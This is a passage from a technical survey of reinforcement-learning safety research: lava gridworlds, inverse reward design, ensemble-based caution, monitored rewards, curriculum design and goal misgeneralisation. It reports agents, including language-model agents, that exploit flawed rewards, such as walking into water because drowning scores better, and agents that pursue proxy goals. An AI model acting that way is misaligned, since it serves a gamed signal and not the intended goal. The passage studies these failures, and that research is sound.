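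This pattern makes sense because a hidden joint angle carries over from one moment to the next, so an agent can infer it from recent movements, as it can infer a payload. The theorem instead assumes that the hidden variable is drawn afresh at random each time. When a hidden variable persists, an agent with memory has an advantage that reward shaping cannot give an agent without it, provided the memory is trained successfully.

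The choice of learner also affects whether shaping has any effect. The paper avoids algorithms such as PPO, which add up rewards over several steps, because most of the shaping terms cancel in the sum before the agent can learn from them. The experiment with the car in the valley used PPO, so this may partly explain why the distance potential had no effect, although the record of the car's greatest distance did help the same algorithm.

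### Harm on the way to an unchanged optimum

The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell applies to any potential, even a badly wrong one, so the face-value potentials in the lava worlds did not change the optimal policy. But after 20,000 steps of training, the learners using those potentials chose an optimal action in only 24 to 59 per cent of squares. If a designer stops training at that point, the theorem does not guarantee what the agent will do.

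A near-optimal return doesn't guarantee safe behavior either. If one bridge in twenty is weak, inspecting has an expected return of 8.7 and crossing unchecked has 8.5. An agent within 0.2 of the best possible return may therefore cross every bridge unchecked and collapse on one in twenty. Shaping has even more influence on an agent that plans only k steps ahead, because the agent may count the loss from a pause but not the later steps that make up for it. Lidayan and colleagues show that a potential no larger than φ_max can reduce such an agent's return over those k steps by up to 2γᵏφ_max. With γ = 0.95 and potentials up to 10, this is about 12 for an agent that looks ten steps ahead and 0.1 for one that looks a hundred ahead.

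Shaping with a correct potential also preserves any faults in the task's reward. In the windy gridworlds, touching lava carries the same penalty as ten steps of walking. If an agent is beside the lava and more than about ten steps from the goal, its best policy may be to walk into the lava, with or without shaping.

The potentials in these experiments are deliberately optimistic, which speeds up learning but makes training less safe. Suppose a robot always takes the action with the highest estimate and starts with an estimate of 10 for every action on the bank. If it inspects first, it earns at most 9, so crossing without inspecting then looks better. Each safe crossing earns 10, which matches the estimate, so the robot keeps crossing without inspecting until a bridge collapses. If one bridge in ten is weak, this happens on the tenth crossing on average. With a starting estimate of 5, a robot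 that happened to inspect first would average about 8.4 and keep inspecting, but one that happened to cross without inspecting would still continue until a collapse.

The learning-speed theorem allows for many such accidents. It limits the number of times the learner tries a clearly poor action to 16c²Hφ_m²ι/Δ², where φ_m is the largest potential, Δ is how much worse the action is, c is a constant and ι is a logarithm. For a grid of 50 squares with four actions and 20,000 training steps, the limit is about 8,300 tries if H = 20 and φ_m, Δ and c are all 1. Real learners will usually need far fewer. Li and colleagues measured regret, which counts each fall into lava as a loss of 1, but did not report the number of falls, which may not matter in a simulator.

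Lidayan and colleagues discuss adding penalties for unpredictable situations to the reward, which could keep a driverless car away from erratic vehicles before it has had an accident. These penalties work only where unpredictable situations tend to be dangerous. For example, a driverless taxi penalized for every unexpected change of advertisement in Times Square would make long detours to avoid the area, even though it is safe.

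## Gridworld experiments on avoiding danger in unfamiliar settings

Researchers often use gridworlds to study how agents respond to unfamiliar settings. In a gridworld, researchers can move a known danger to a new square, or add an object whose reward the agent has never received, and leave everything else the same.

### Lava in a new place

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes an early test of this kind. The agent must get past a lake of lava through a gap of safe ground. It earns 50 points at the goal and loses 1 per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. It trains on a single layout for a million steps. In the test, the gap is one square higher or lower. The agent can see the lava in both layouts, so its problem is like that of the zookeeper with an unfamiliar map.

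Two deep-learning agents, Rainbow and A2C, had average test returns of −72.5 and −78.5. Some ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. An agent that spends the whole episode against a wall scores −100, so these averages don't show how often the agents ran into the lava.

Leike and colleagues describe two ways to pass the test. An agent could look for the lava at each step and steer around it, or it could keep as far from the lava as the training layout allows, so that a small shift does no harm. The wide route is a hedge that would protect even an agent whose sensors did not detect the change.

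Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same test to language models released in 2025. The models saw the grid as text, with no explanation of the goal or the rewards, and had 50 steps. The best possible score was about 40. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged −7 and GPT-5-mini −34. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged −55, which is worse than it would have scored by bumping into a wall for all 50 steps. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini recognised that the lava was dangerous but moved up into it because it wrongly concluded that it was already in line with the gap.

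Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Models of every size did well on the lava task. On another gridworld, an island surrounded by water, most of them learned to walk into the water. Each step lost 1 point and drowning ended the episode, so drowning scored better than wandering without finding the goal. One run of the largest model learned to reach the goal, but other runs of the same model did not.

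### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers can also forget to mention a danger. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to meet only dirt paths and grass. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, and crosses it because that is the shortest route to the target.

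Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. They assume that she probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. Let w be the true reward for each type of ground, w̃ the reward she wrote, and φ̃ the average number of squares of each type that a robot following w̃ would visit in training. Then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

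P(w) is the robot's belief before it sees the written reward, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The product w·φ̃ is the true value of the behaviour that her reward produces in training. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she might have written instead, so it measures how well she could have done.

The training map has no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero for every reward Alice might have written. The true reward for lava therefore has no effect on exp(β w·φ̃) or Z(w). If the robot's initial beliefs about lava and other ground were independent, its belief about lava does not change. Alice's failure to penalise lava gives the robot no evidence about lava's true reward, because a penalty would have made no difference in the places where she expected to use her reward.

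A robot that knows this can still enter the lava. Suppose the reward for a lava square is −20, −1 or 10, with equal probability, and a shortcut over one such square saves steps worth 4. Compared with the detour, the shortcut gains −16, 3 or 14. The average gain is about 0.3, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Such a robot treats the average reward as the true one and ignores its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of possible rewards from the robot's belief and choose the route by maximin over that set, which in this example gives the detour.

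The experiments used random maps in which 5 per cent of the squares were lava. Robots using the method entered lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors disagreed. In training, both sensors identified the ground correctly, so Alice could have based her reward on either. In the test, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The robot hedged by going to a target that both sensors recognised.

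In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. All the methods did worse when she trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and targets and based the reward on its output, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

The choice of zero point for rewards can change which route a robot takes when it plans for the worst reward, but not when it plans for expected reward. If the designer sets the value of one route to zero under every possible reward, the robot takes another route only if that route is better under every possible reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried using the starting square as the zero point, which makes the robot stay where it is when rewards are very uncertain. Comparing each route with typical behaviour in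 training worked best, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to the training map.

Staying put is an acceptable response to lava, but the same rule would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar object that was valuable, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer further questions. The method also assumes that rewards are linear in what the robot observes. If the robot saw each type of ground only as a mixture of red, green and blue, there might be no linear reward that penalised only lava.

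### Nine networks and a blocker

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tests whether an agent can avoid a danger it has met many times when the layout is new. Each layout is a grid of 25 squares with one lava square and one goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, touching lava gives −1, and running out of time after 50 steps gives 0. In one version the agent sees the whole grid. In the other it sees only the squares around it and uncovers the rest as it moves.

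The researchers varied the number of training layouts and tested on new ones. Their basic agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table. Even with 1,000 training layouts, and after it stopped improving on them, the agent still walked into lava on new ones. When it failed to reach the goal, it often ended in the lava instead of harmlessly running out of time. In earlier work on similar gridworlds, perfect results had required 10,000 layouts.

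One modification was to train nine networks from different random starting points and average their estimates of each action's value. In one published example, one of the nine networks preferred the move into the lava, but the average did not. Another modification was to train a classifier, called a blocker, on the agent's own past accidents. At test time, the blocker rejects any move with too high a predicted chance of ending in lava, and the agent tries its next-best move. If the blocker rejects every move, the episode stops. Both modifications reduced the share of new layouts in which the agent ended up in lava, even when there were very few training layouts, but neither made the agent perfect.

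Averaging works only if the networks make different mistakes. Suppose each of nine networks chooses a fatal move in 10 per cent of new layouts. If their mistakes are independent, most of them will choose a fatal move in about 0.09 per cent of layouts. If they all go wrong in the same layouts, the figure remains 10 per cent. Different initial weights lead the networks to different choices where the training layouts don't determine the right move, but they don't help if training on those layouts produces the same mistake in every network.

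With more than 100 training layouts, the agent with a blocker reached the goal less often than the basic agent, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker was rejecting safe moves. They consider this a good trade-off because they count running out of time as an acceptable failure. That is reasonable for a robot on an empty grid, but a driverless car that stops in the fast lane because it has rejected every option is still in danger. The designer has to decide whether refusing to act is safe in a given task before counting timeouts as harmless.

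### Why the gains faded in CoinRun

Kenton and colleagues repeated the ensemble test in CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels where the agent runs and jumps from left to right to collect a coin. They removed every hazard except lava. For each training set size (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels), they trained five agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The five agents then chose each action together, either by majority vote or by averaging their preferences for each action.

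With 10 training levels, the ensembles did slightly better than a single agent on new levels. Otherwise they fell into lava and collected the coin about as often as a single agent. An agent using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, did worse than the basic agent.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the delay between mistake and accident explains the difference. On the grid, the fatal move is the one into the lava. In CoinRun, the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, with no way to change course. The ensemble therefore has to detect a bad jump before take-off. A blocker that looks one step ahead would have the same problem, because it would intervene only when the agent was already in the air.

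This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The grid agents used nine networks and Q-learning, while the CoinRun agents used five networks and PPO. On the grid, running out of time gave a higher reward than touching lava. In CoinRun both gave −5, so apart from discounting and the delay before a timeout, the agents had no reason during training to prefer waiting to a risky jump.

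### Learning which action is cautious

A blocker needs examples of accidents, and a rule such as "stop if unsure" needs a designer who knows that stopping is safe. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent meant to need neither the examples nor the designer's knowledge. The agent learns from ordinary rewards which actions are reliable, then prefers those actions in unfamiliar situations.

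In the simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25. The researchers think of it as asking for help, but the agent isn't told this. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters and gets no reward or further training.

The method trains 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards from the same digits. Their predictions agree for digits but differ for a picture of a boot. Suppose 40 per cent of them predict a reward of 1 for calling the boot an 8 and the rest predict 0. The average prediction is 0.4, so an agent that acts on the average calls it an 8. An agent that plans for unfavourable predictions instead chooses the eleventh action, because all the networks have learned that it earns 0.25 whatever the picture is.

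The algorithm finds such a policy by repeatedly drawing N networks, picking the k under which the current policy does worst, and adjusting the policy to do better on average across those k. Setting k = N ignores the uncertainty, while setting k = 1 and N = 20 (1-of-20) is very cautious. For large N, the criterion approaches the average of the worst fraction k/N of possible rewards, like the worst tenth at the bridge.

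When it planned for one picture at a time, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 89 per cent of clothing pictures and 68 per cent of letters. Policies that relied on a single network asked for help on only 1 or 2 per cent. On familiar digits, the cautious policies asked for help less than 2 per cent of the time, and every policy identified at least 96.9 per cent correctly, so caution did not spoil ordinary performance in this task.

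The effect was much weaker when the algorithm planned for a whole collection of pictures at once. The 1-of-20 policy then asked for help on 29 per cent of clothing pictures and at most about 6 per cent of letters. A network that is pessimistic about one boot may be optimistic about the next, so few networks are pessimistic about the whole collection, and planning for the worst of them has less effect.

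The amount of caution also depends on the reward for help, which the designer chooses. When the researchers lowered it to 0.1, the cautious policies asked for help less often. At 0.5, they asked on almost every unfamiliar picture.

In the next task, no single action is always safe. Naming digit a earns a reward of a + 1 if correct and loses (a + 2)/9 if wrong. An uninformed guess averages −0.1 whichever digit the agent names, but a wrong 0 loses only 0.22 while a wrong 9 loses 1.22. The cautious policies shifted towards low digits when shown clothing, without any instruction that low digits were safer. In another version, asking for help was worthwhile only when a signal showed that help was available, and the cautious policies asked only when it was.

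Training on too few digits removed the caution. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and used 1 per cent of the training digits, the cautious policies asked for help no more often than the others, because the networks had not learned that asking for help, the eleventh action, was reliable. With 10 per cent of the digits, the caution returned and was stronger than with the full set. An agent therefore needs enough experience to learn what is safe, as well as a way to notice what is unfamiliar.

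### Agreement on the wrong answer

Suppose the delivery robot has crossed only sound stone bridges and now reaches one made of rope. It can cross or take the road, which gives a reward of 4. Eight of its ten networks predict a reward of 10 for crossing, and two predict 0. The average is 8, so a robot that ignores uncertainty will cross. A robot that averages only the two worst predictions gets 0 and will take the road. But if a stone bridge has a crack deep inside and looks like all the others, every network predicts 10, and the robot will cross whatever the values of k and N.

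Networks can also give the same answer on an unfamiliar input. Mohammedalamen and colleagues report that the letters on which the 1-of-20 policy did not ask for help were those that look like digits, such as o, s and z. This is plausible, since every network trained on digits will probably treat an o as a 0. But in an appendix to the same paper, they report that the policies asked for help more often on these letters, so the published evidence does not settle which account is correct.

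The method did carry over to a small driving task. In training, obstacles appear only beside the road, and hitting one subtracts twice the car's speed from the reward. In the test, they also appear on the road. Each square of forward movement earns 1, so if the same penalty applies on the road, a car that hits an obstacle there at speed 3 gains 3 and loses 6. Some networks in the ensemble apply the same penalty on the road and others do not. The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit obstacles less often and at lower speeds. The other policies nearly always drove at full speed, as they had in training.

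The car could see two squares ahead and travel up to three squares per step, so slowing down made sense when obstacles might appear suddenly. However, the algorithm had an exact model of how each action would move the car, and only the rewards were uncertain. It would not handle a road with unknown grip, where the effect of braking is uncertain. It also used a table of states. The ensemble of 2,000 networks took about 50 hours on a graphics processor for each experiment with images.

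### Rewards that the agent cannot see

The agents discussed so far saw every reward during training. But a robot that waters plants may learn whether it did well only when its owner is at home. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) study such agents in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*. A Mon-MDP adds to an ordinary MDP a monitor that determines when the agent sees its reward. Rewards count towards the agent's return even when it doesn't see them.

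A robot lives on a grid of 100 squares with eight plants. Watering a dry plant earns 1, watering a wet one loses 1, and spilling water on the floor loses 0.2. In the first experiment, the robot can monitor any step, which reveals that step's reward but subtracts 0.2. An agent that treated unseen rewards as zero never stopped monitoring, because watering a dry plant appeared to be worth 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it. An agent that learned only from steps with visible rewards kept monitoring whenever it watered. A third agent trained a network to predict rewards from those it had seen and used the predictions when the reward was hidden. It soon stopped monitoring, and its return came close to the best possible.

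Prediction also helped when the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room. No policy is provably best here, because plants on the right might need different treatment. The robot watered them the same way as those on the left and did equally well on both sides. The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering one gives a reward of −1. The robot never saw this penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants.

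Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralisation. They measure it by dividing the average squared error of the predicted rewards where the robot could not see them by the error where it could. The ratio was 1.004 in the room with only plants and more than two billion in the room with cacti. The second ratio is huge mainly because the error on visible rewards was almost zero, since predicting 1 when the truth is −1 gives a squared error of only 4. The robot's accuracy on visible rewards was therefore no guide to its accuracy on hidden ones.

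The robot's cautious policies came from applying the k-of-N method to 500 trained reward networks. The robot saw the rewards for both plants and cacti in the left half, while the right half also contained new species. It recognised each species by a three-digit code, 1-1-0 for ordinary plants and 0-1-1 for cacti. The last two columns of the table compare the cautious policies with one based on a single reward network.

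| Plant | Waterings per episode, one network | 5-of-10 policy | 1-of-10 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, left half | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
| Ordinary, right half | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| New species 1-0-0 | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| New species 1-1-1 | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |
| New species 0-1-0 | 0.01 | × 0.27 | × 0.25 |

None of the policies watered the other two new species, 0-0-1 and 1-0-1. The high figure for 1-0-0 can be explained if the networks learned something like subtracting the third digit from the first. This gives 1 for an ordinary plant and −1 for a cactus, which matches the rewards in training. It also gives 1 for 1-0-0 and no more than 0 for the other new species, so such a network would treat 1-0-0 as a plant, although nothing in its training showed that it was one.

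The cautious policies watered 1-0-0 about 0.8 times per episode, compared with 4 for a single network, and watered ordinary plants more often. The published comparison doesn't use the plain average of all 500 networks, so averaging alone may account for part of the drop. Averaging probably also explains why the cautious policies did better on ordinary plants. Moving from 5-of-10 to the much more cautious 1-of-10 made little further difference to how often the policy watered 1-0-0.

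Leaving a new species dry also may not be the safe choice. This avoids a mistake if the plant is a cactus, but a plant that needs water will die, and the robot won't learn that it was wrong because it never sees the reward. Occasionally asking the owner would be better than either policy.

### When to ask for help

The theorems of Plaut and colleagues on asking a mentor assume a perfect measure of unfamiliarity. Experiments have to use imperfect ones, such as disagreement within an ensemble. Kenton and colleagues tested whether this could warn a human that a CoinRun agent was about to fall into lava. At each step they calculated

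U = αμ + βσ,

where μ is the average of the five agents' estimates of future return, σ is the standard deviation of those estimates, and α and β are weights. An alarm sounds when U passes a threshold. They recorded one run on each of 1,000 new levels and compared the share of real accidents that the alarm caught with the share of safe steps on which it sounded.

For agents trained on 10 levels, including σ improved the prediction of an accident on the next step. It helped less for agents trained on 25 levels, and even less for accidents up to ten steps ahead, which were harder to predict with or without σ. Predictions were most accurate one step before the lava, but by then the agent is usually in mid-air and a human who takes over can't save it.

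Accidents are also rare, so even a good alarm may give mostly false warnings. Suppose one step in 200 leads to an accident within ten steps, and the alarm detects 90 per cent of these but also sounds on 5 per cent of safe steps. In 10,000 steps it will give 45 correct warnings and about 500 false ones, and a supervisor might well stop responding to it.

CoinRun agents can also learn the wrong goal, a problem that is harder to detect. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents could run past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses the same task to study several rules for when an agent should ask a supervisor for help, each based on a different measure of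 the agent's uncertainty.

Such rules depend on the agent being unsure at the right moment. An agent that has learned to run right may be certain about its next move as it passes the coin. Adding more agents with the same training won't help if they have all learned the same habit. Networks trained on digits disagree about a picture of a boot because none of them has learned what to do with it, whereas these agents have learned a clear but wrong answer.

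The 2024 experiments don't subtract a fixed penalty for each request for help, because the value of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications. Instead, they compare performance with the percentage of steps on which the agent asks for help. This avoids choosing an arbitrary penalty, but the percentage doesn't show when the agent asked. In a 200-step run, an agent that asks 20 times as it approaches the coin has the same percentage as one that asks 20 times after reaching the far wall. Asking late in CoinRun may lose only time, because the agent can turn back, but a delivery robot that waits to ask until a bridge is giving way can't benefit from the answer.

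## Benchmark experiments on which training levels produce robust policies

Moving the coin in some of the training levels might have stopped the CoinRun agents from learning to run right regardless of where the coin was. A level generator can produce far more levels than an agent could play, so the designer needs a rule for choosing among them. Some rules greatly improve what an agent learns about rare situations, but they can mislead it about things it can't observe.

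### Three ways to pick the next level

A level generator is a program that turns a list of settings, such as the positions of walls, into a playable level. The simplest way to choose the settings is at random, as in domain randomisation, but the most instructive levels may then rarely appear. If a difficult racetrack needs five independent features that each occur in 10 per cent of tracks, only one random track in 100,000 has them all.

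The alternative is to have a second program, the teacher, choose levels based on the agent's performance. It could choose the levels where the agent's return is lowest, or those where its regret is highest. These can be very different levels, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| Level | Share of random draws | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open maze | 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
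| Maze with a long detour | 9% | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Maze with the goal walled in | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that looks for the lowest return always picks the last maze, while one that looks for the highest regret picks the detour. The agent can't learn anything in the last maze because every policy scores zero there. As it improves on the detour, its regret falls and the teacher moves on to another level. Researchers call this approach unsupervised environment design. If the teacher and the agent reach an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the agent has a minimax-regret policy.

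The teacher rarely knows the best possible return, so it has to estimate regret. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) builds on robust prioritised level replay (PLR), in which the teacher stores the highest-scoring levels it has found. In some episodes the teacher scores a new random level without training the agent on it, and in the others the agent trains on a stored level. The score is usually based on how badly the agent predicted its own future return. This is a crude substitute for regret, partly because prediction errors tend to be larger where rewards are larger.

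The teacher also has to revisit old levels, because their scores go out of date as the agent changes. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, used a setting in which 30 per cent of replays depend on how long ago the agent last played a level, and the rest depend on the level's rank by score. That setting weights each level by one over its rank to the tenth power, so the top level gets 99.9 per cent of the score-based replays, or about 70 per cent of all replays, until its score drops.

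Jiang tested an earlier version of the method on all 16 Procgen games. Compared with random sampling, it significantly reduced the gap between training and test returns in seven games. A method that trains on altered versions of the images reduced the gap in five, and combining the two methods reduced it in ten.

Poor regret estimates can also cause a teacher to choose poor training levels. Another method, PAIRED, trains two agents and estimates regret as the difference between their returns. In racing experiments, its teacher often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent. PLR chose the hardest of the random tracks, which looked more like real circuits such as the Nürburgring.

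### Four linked policies on resampled levels

A designer with a fixed set of levels can still change how the agent uses them. This is the approach of LEEP, the algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues derived from the epistemic POMDP. It uses different samples of the training levels to stand in for the many environments that fit the agent's training, and it works as follows:

1. It draws levels at random from the training set, with replacement, to make four overlapping sets. If each set consists of 200 draws from 200 levels, it contains about 127 different levels.
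2. It trains one policy on each set with PPO.
3. It combines the four policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action, then rescaling these so that they add up to 1.
4. During training, it penalises each policy for differing from the combined policy.

Suppose that all four policies go left at a familiar junction with probability 0.98. The combined policy does the same, and there is no penalty. At an unfamiliar junction, three policies go left with probability 0.98 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.98. The highest probability for each direction is 0.98, so the combined policy goes left or right with equal probability. An ordinary average would go left 74 per cent of the time. LEEP therefore randomises where the policies disagree and acts consistently elsewhere, which an entropy bonus cannot do. The penalty at the second junction is about 0.6 for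 each policy, which pushes the policies towards behaviour that works in all four sets.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games known for a large gap between training and test returns. They used 200 training levels, the easier difficulty setting and five random seeds. LEEP had clearly higher test returns than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish it matched PPO, with less variation between seeds. LEEP's four policies together trained for the same number of steps as PPO, so each had only a quarter of PPO's experience.

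With 50 Maze training levels, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from, while LEEP's did not decline. PPO may have kept repeating its first mistake, as the standard agent did in the clothing task.

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of LEEP to see which mattered. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty beat PPO but not the full method. Averaging the policies, instead of taking the highest probabilities, lowered test returns. Distral, a similar algorithm for learning several tasks at once, sped up learning on the training levels but did not improve results on new ones.

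These comparisons support the method better than the theorem behind it does. The theorem guarantees the best policy for the sampled environments if the weight on the penalty is large enough. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and four policies, the weight has to be at least √2/(0.01² × 4), or about 3,500. The experiments used a weight of 1, which the researchers chose by a search on Maze, and the practical penalty leaves out a square root that the theorem requires. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that four samples only very roughly represent all the environments consistent with the training levels, but they could not fit more policies into GPU memory without slowing training considerably.

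### Apples, bananas and a distorted probability

A teacher changes how often the agent trains on each kind of level. Jiang and colleagues show that this can be harmful when the agent has to guess a hidden variable.

In the first task, an agent walks through up to eight rooms, kicking each locked door between them until it opens. Kicking a wall by mistake injures the agent and can eventually kill it. In the last room it eats either an apple or a banana, but only one of them is correct in each level and nothing reveals which. The apple is correct in 70 per cent of levels and then gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct in the other 30 per cent and then gives 10. Always choosing the apple therefore earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. The banana is the better choice unless the apple is correct in more than 10/13 of levels, or about 77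 per cent.

An agent that has learned to eat the banana has a regret of 3 in every apple level and none in banana levels, so a regret-seeking teacher shows it apple levels. Once these make up more than 77 per cent of its training, the agent does better by switching to the apple. Its regret is now 10 in every banana level, so the teacher switches to banana levels. This cycle can continue throughout training. In the experiments, the share of apple levels swung widely, and the agent never settled on the banana.

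The simplest remedy, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, is to let the teacher control the number of rooms but draw the correct fruit at its true rate. Over ten runs of 200 million steps, the agent trained this way learned to choose the banana and get through more rooms than the other agents. Random sampling also kept the fruit at its true rate, but the agent struggled with the doors and its average return levelled off at about 1.0. The agent trained by the ordinary regret-seeking teacher performed worst.

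Minimax regret accounts for only a small part of the problem. If the agent eats the apple with probability x, its expected regret is 3(1 − x) in apple levels and 10x in banana levels. These are equal at x = 3/13, so the minimax-regret policy eats the apple 23 per cent of the time and averages about 2.8, which is 0.2 below the optimum. The agent trained by the regret-seeking teacher did far worse because training never got close to the equilibrium. The harm was smaller when the true share of apple levels was 50 or 30 per cent, since the teacher then had to distort the share much more to change the best choice.

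The delivery robot faces the same kind of guess if one bridge in ten is weak and it can't inspect them. At equilibrium, a regret-seeking teacher would make one bridge in five weak, and the robot would cross only a fifth of the time, for an average reward of 4.6. Grounding corrects this distortion, so the robot always crosses and averages 7, but the bridge collapses on one trip in ten instead of one in fifty. A designer who thinks a reward of −20 understates the harm of a collapse might prefer the policy trained without grounding.

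### Driving on invisible ice

Naive grounding is enough in the fruit task because the hidden variable matters only at the last step. In driving, hidden ice affects the whole trip, and a car that encounters ice in training only as often as it really occurs rarely gets to practise recovering from a slide. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose SAMPLR, which lets the teacher choose icy roads but corrects what the agent learns on them.

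In the driving task, some tiles of the track have black ice that does not appear in the camera image. On these tiles the car can neither accelerate nor brake. Each track has its own probability that a tile has ice, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 15, which has an average of 1/16, or about 6 per cent.

While the agent drives on the teacher's track, a second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion at every step. It keeps the ice on the tiles that the car has already crossed but redraws the ice on all the others, using the probability that follows from what has happened so far. If the car has crossed n icy and m dry tiles, the expected share of ice ahead is

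(1 + n)/(16 + n + m).

After ten icy and ten dry tiles, this is 11/36 (31 per cent), and after 20 dry tiles it is 1/36 (3 per cent). The second simulator carries out the agent's next action on the redrawn road, and the agent learns from the resulting reward and next state. The agent therefore gets more practice in rare situations, such as sliding towards a bend, without learning a false probability of ice around the bend.

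The correction works because the best action after a given history depends only on what is likely to happen next, so the teacher can change how often that history occurs without changing the best action. Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible result under this training is also within ε of the best on the histories of every level, including very rare ones. Training on random samples gives this guarantee only on average over all levels.

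Each agent trained for 5 million steps and was tested on longer tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random sampling | PLR | PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic rate | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
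| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding at the realistic rate and better on icier tracks. PLR did worst in every row. Its teacher gave the agent less ice than random sampling would have, not more as one might expect, because the agent earned more on dry tracks and so had higher estimated regret there.

The advantage at 40 per cent ice could not have shown up in the average. Under the realistic distribution, the chance that a track has more than 40 per cent ice is 0.6¹⁵, or about one in 2,100, so even a gain of 100 points on those tracks would raise the overall average by about 0.05. Designers who care about such conditions have to test them separately.

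The statistical evidence looks weaker than Jiang and colleagues claim. They report p-values below 0.001 at 40 and 60 per cent ice and below 0.05 at 80 per cent. But at 40 per cent, the standard errors are 11 for SAMPLR and 41 for random sampling, so the difference of 100 is about 2.4 standard errors. That gives a p-value of about 0.04 in a simple comparison of the ten runs. At 80 per cent, the same comparison isn't significant. They may have used another test, for example one that treats each track separately. All the returns at 60 and 80 per cent are negative, so none of these agents could really drive in such conditions.

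SAMPLR needs a simulator that the program can reset to any chosen state, which is common in simulation but not possible on a real road. It also needs the true distribution of the hidden variable, or enough real samples to estimate it. The designer of a game of chance knows the odds, but the frequency of rotten bridges or icy roads in a new region may be unknown, and an agent trained with the wrong frequency will base its decisions on a false belief. The teacher's levels must also include every variant that can occur in use. The driving experiment used an exact copy of the simulator and an exact formula for the belief, so it does not show how well the method works when the program has to learn either of them.

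### A mouse that looks for the corner

Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, because the agent can see everything it needs. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a mouse in a maze. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner during training. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner does just as well when the cheese is there as one that has learned to look for cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else, the first mouse still finds its way to the corner and stays there.

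They call the corner a proxy goal and divide levels by whether it matters which goal the mouse pursues. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible. Distinguishing levels make up a small share α of levels in training and a larger share β after deployment.

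The first theorem concerns expected return, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. It assumes that training can end at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, because real training stops a little short of the optimum. If α is no larger than ε, one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment, and its true return there is more than βC below the best possible.

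The proof constructs such a policy by making it pursue the proxy goal in every level. The policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. With α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.8, the policy is at most 0.01 below the optimum in training and more than 0.8 below it after deployment. The theorem shows that training could end with this policy, but not how likely that is.

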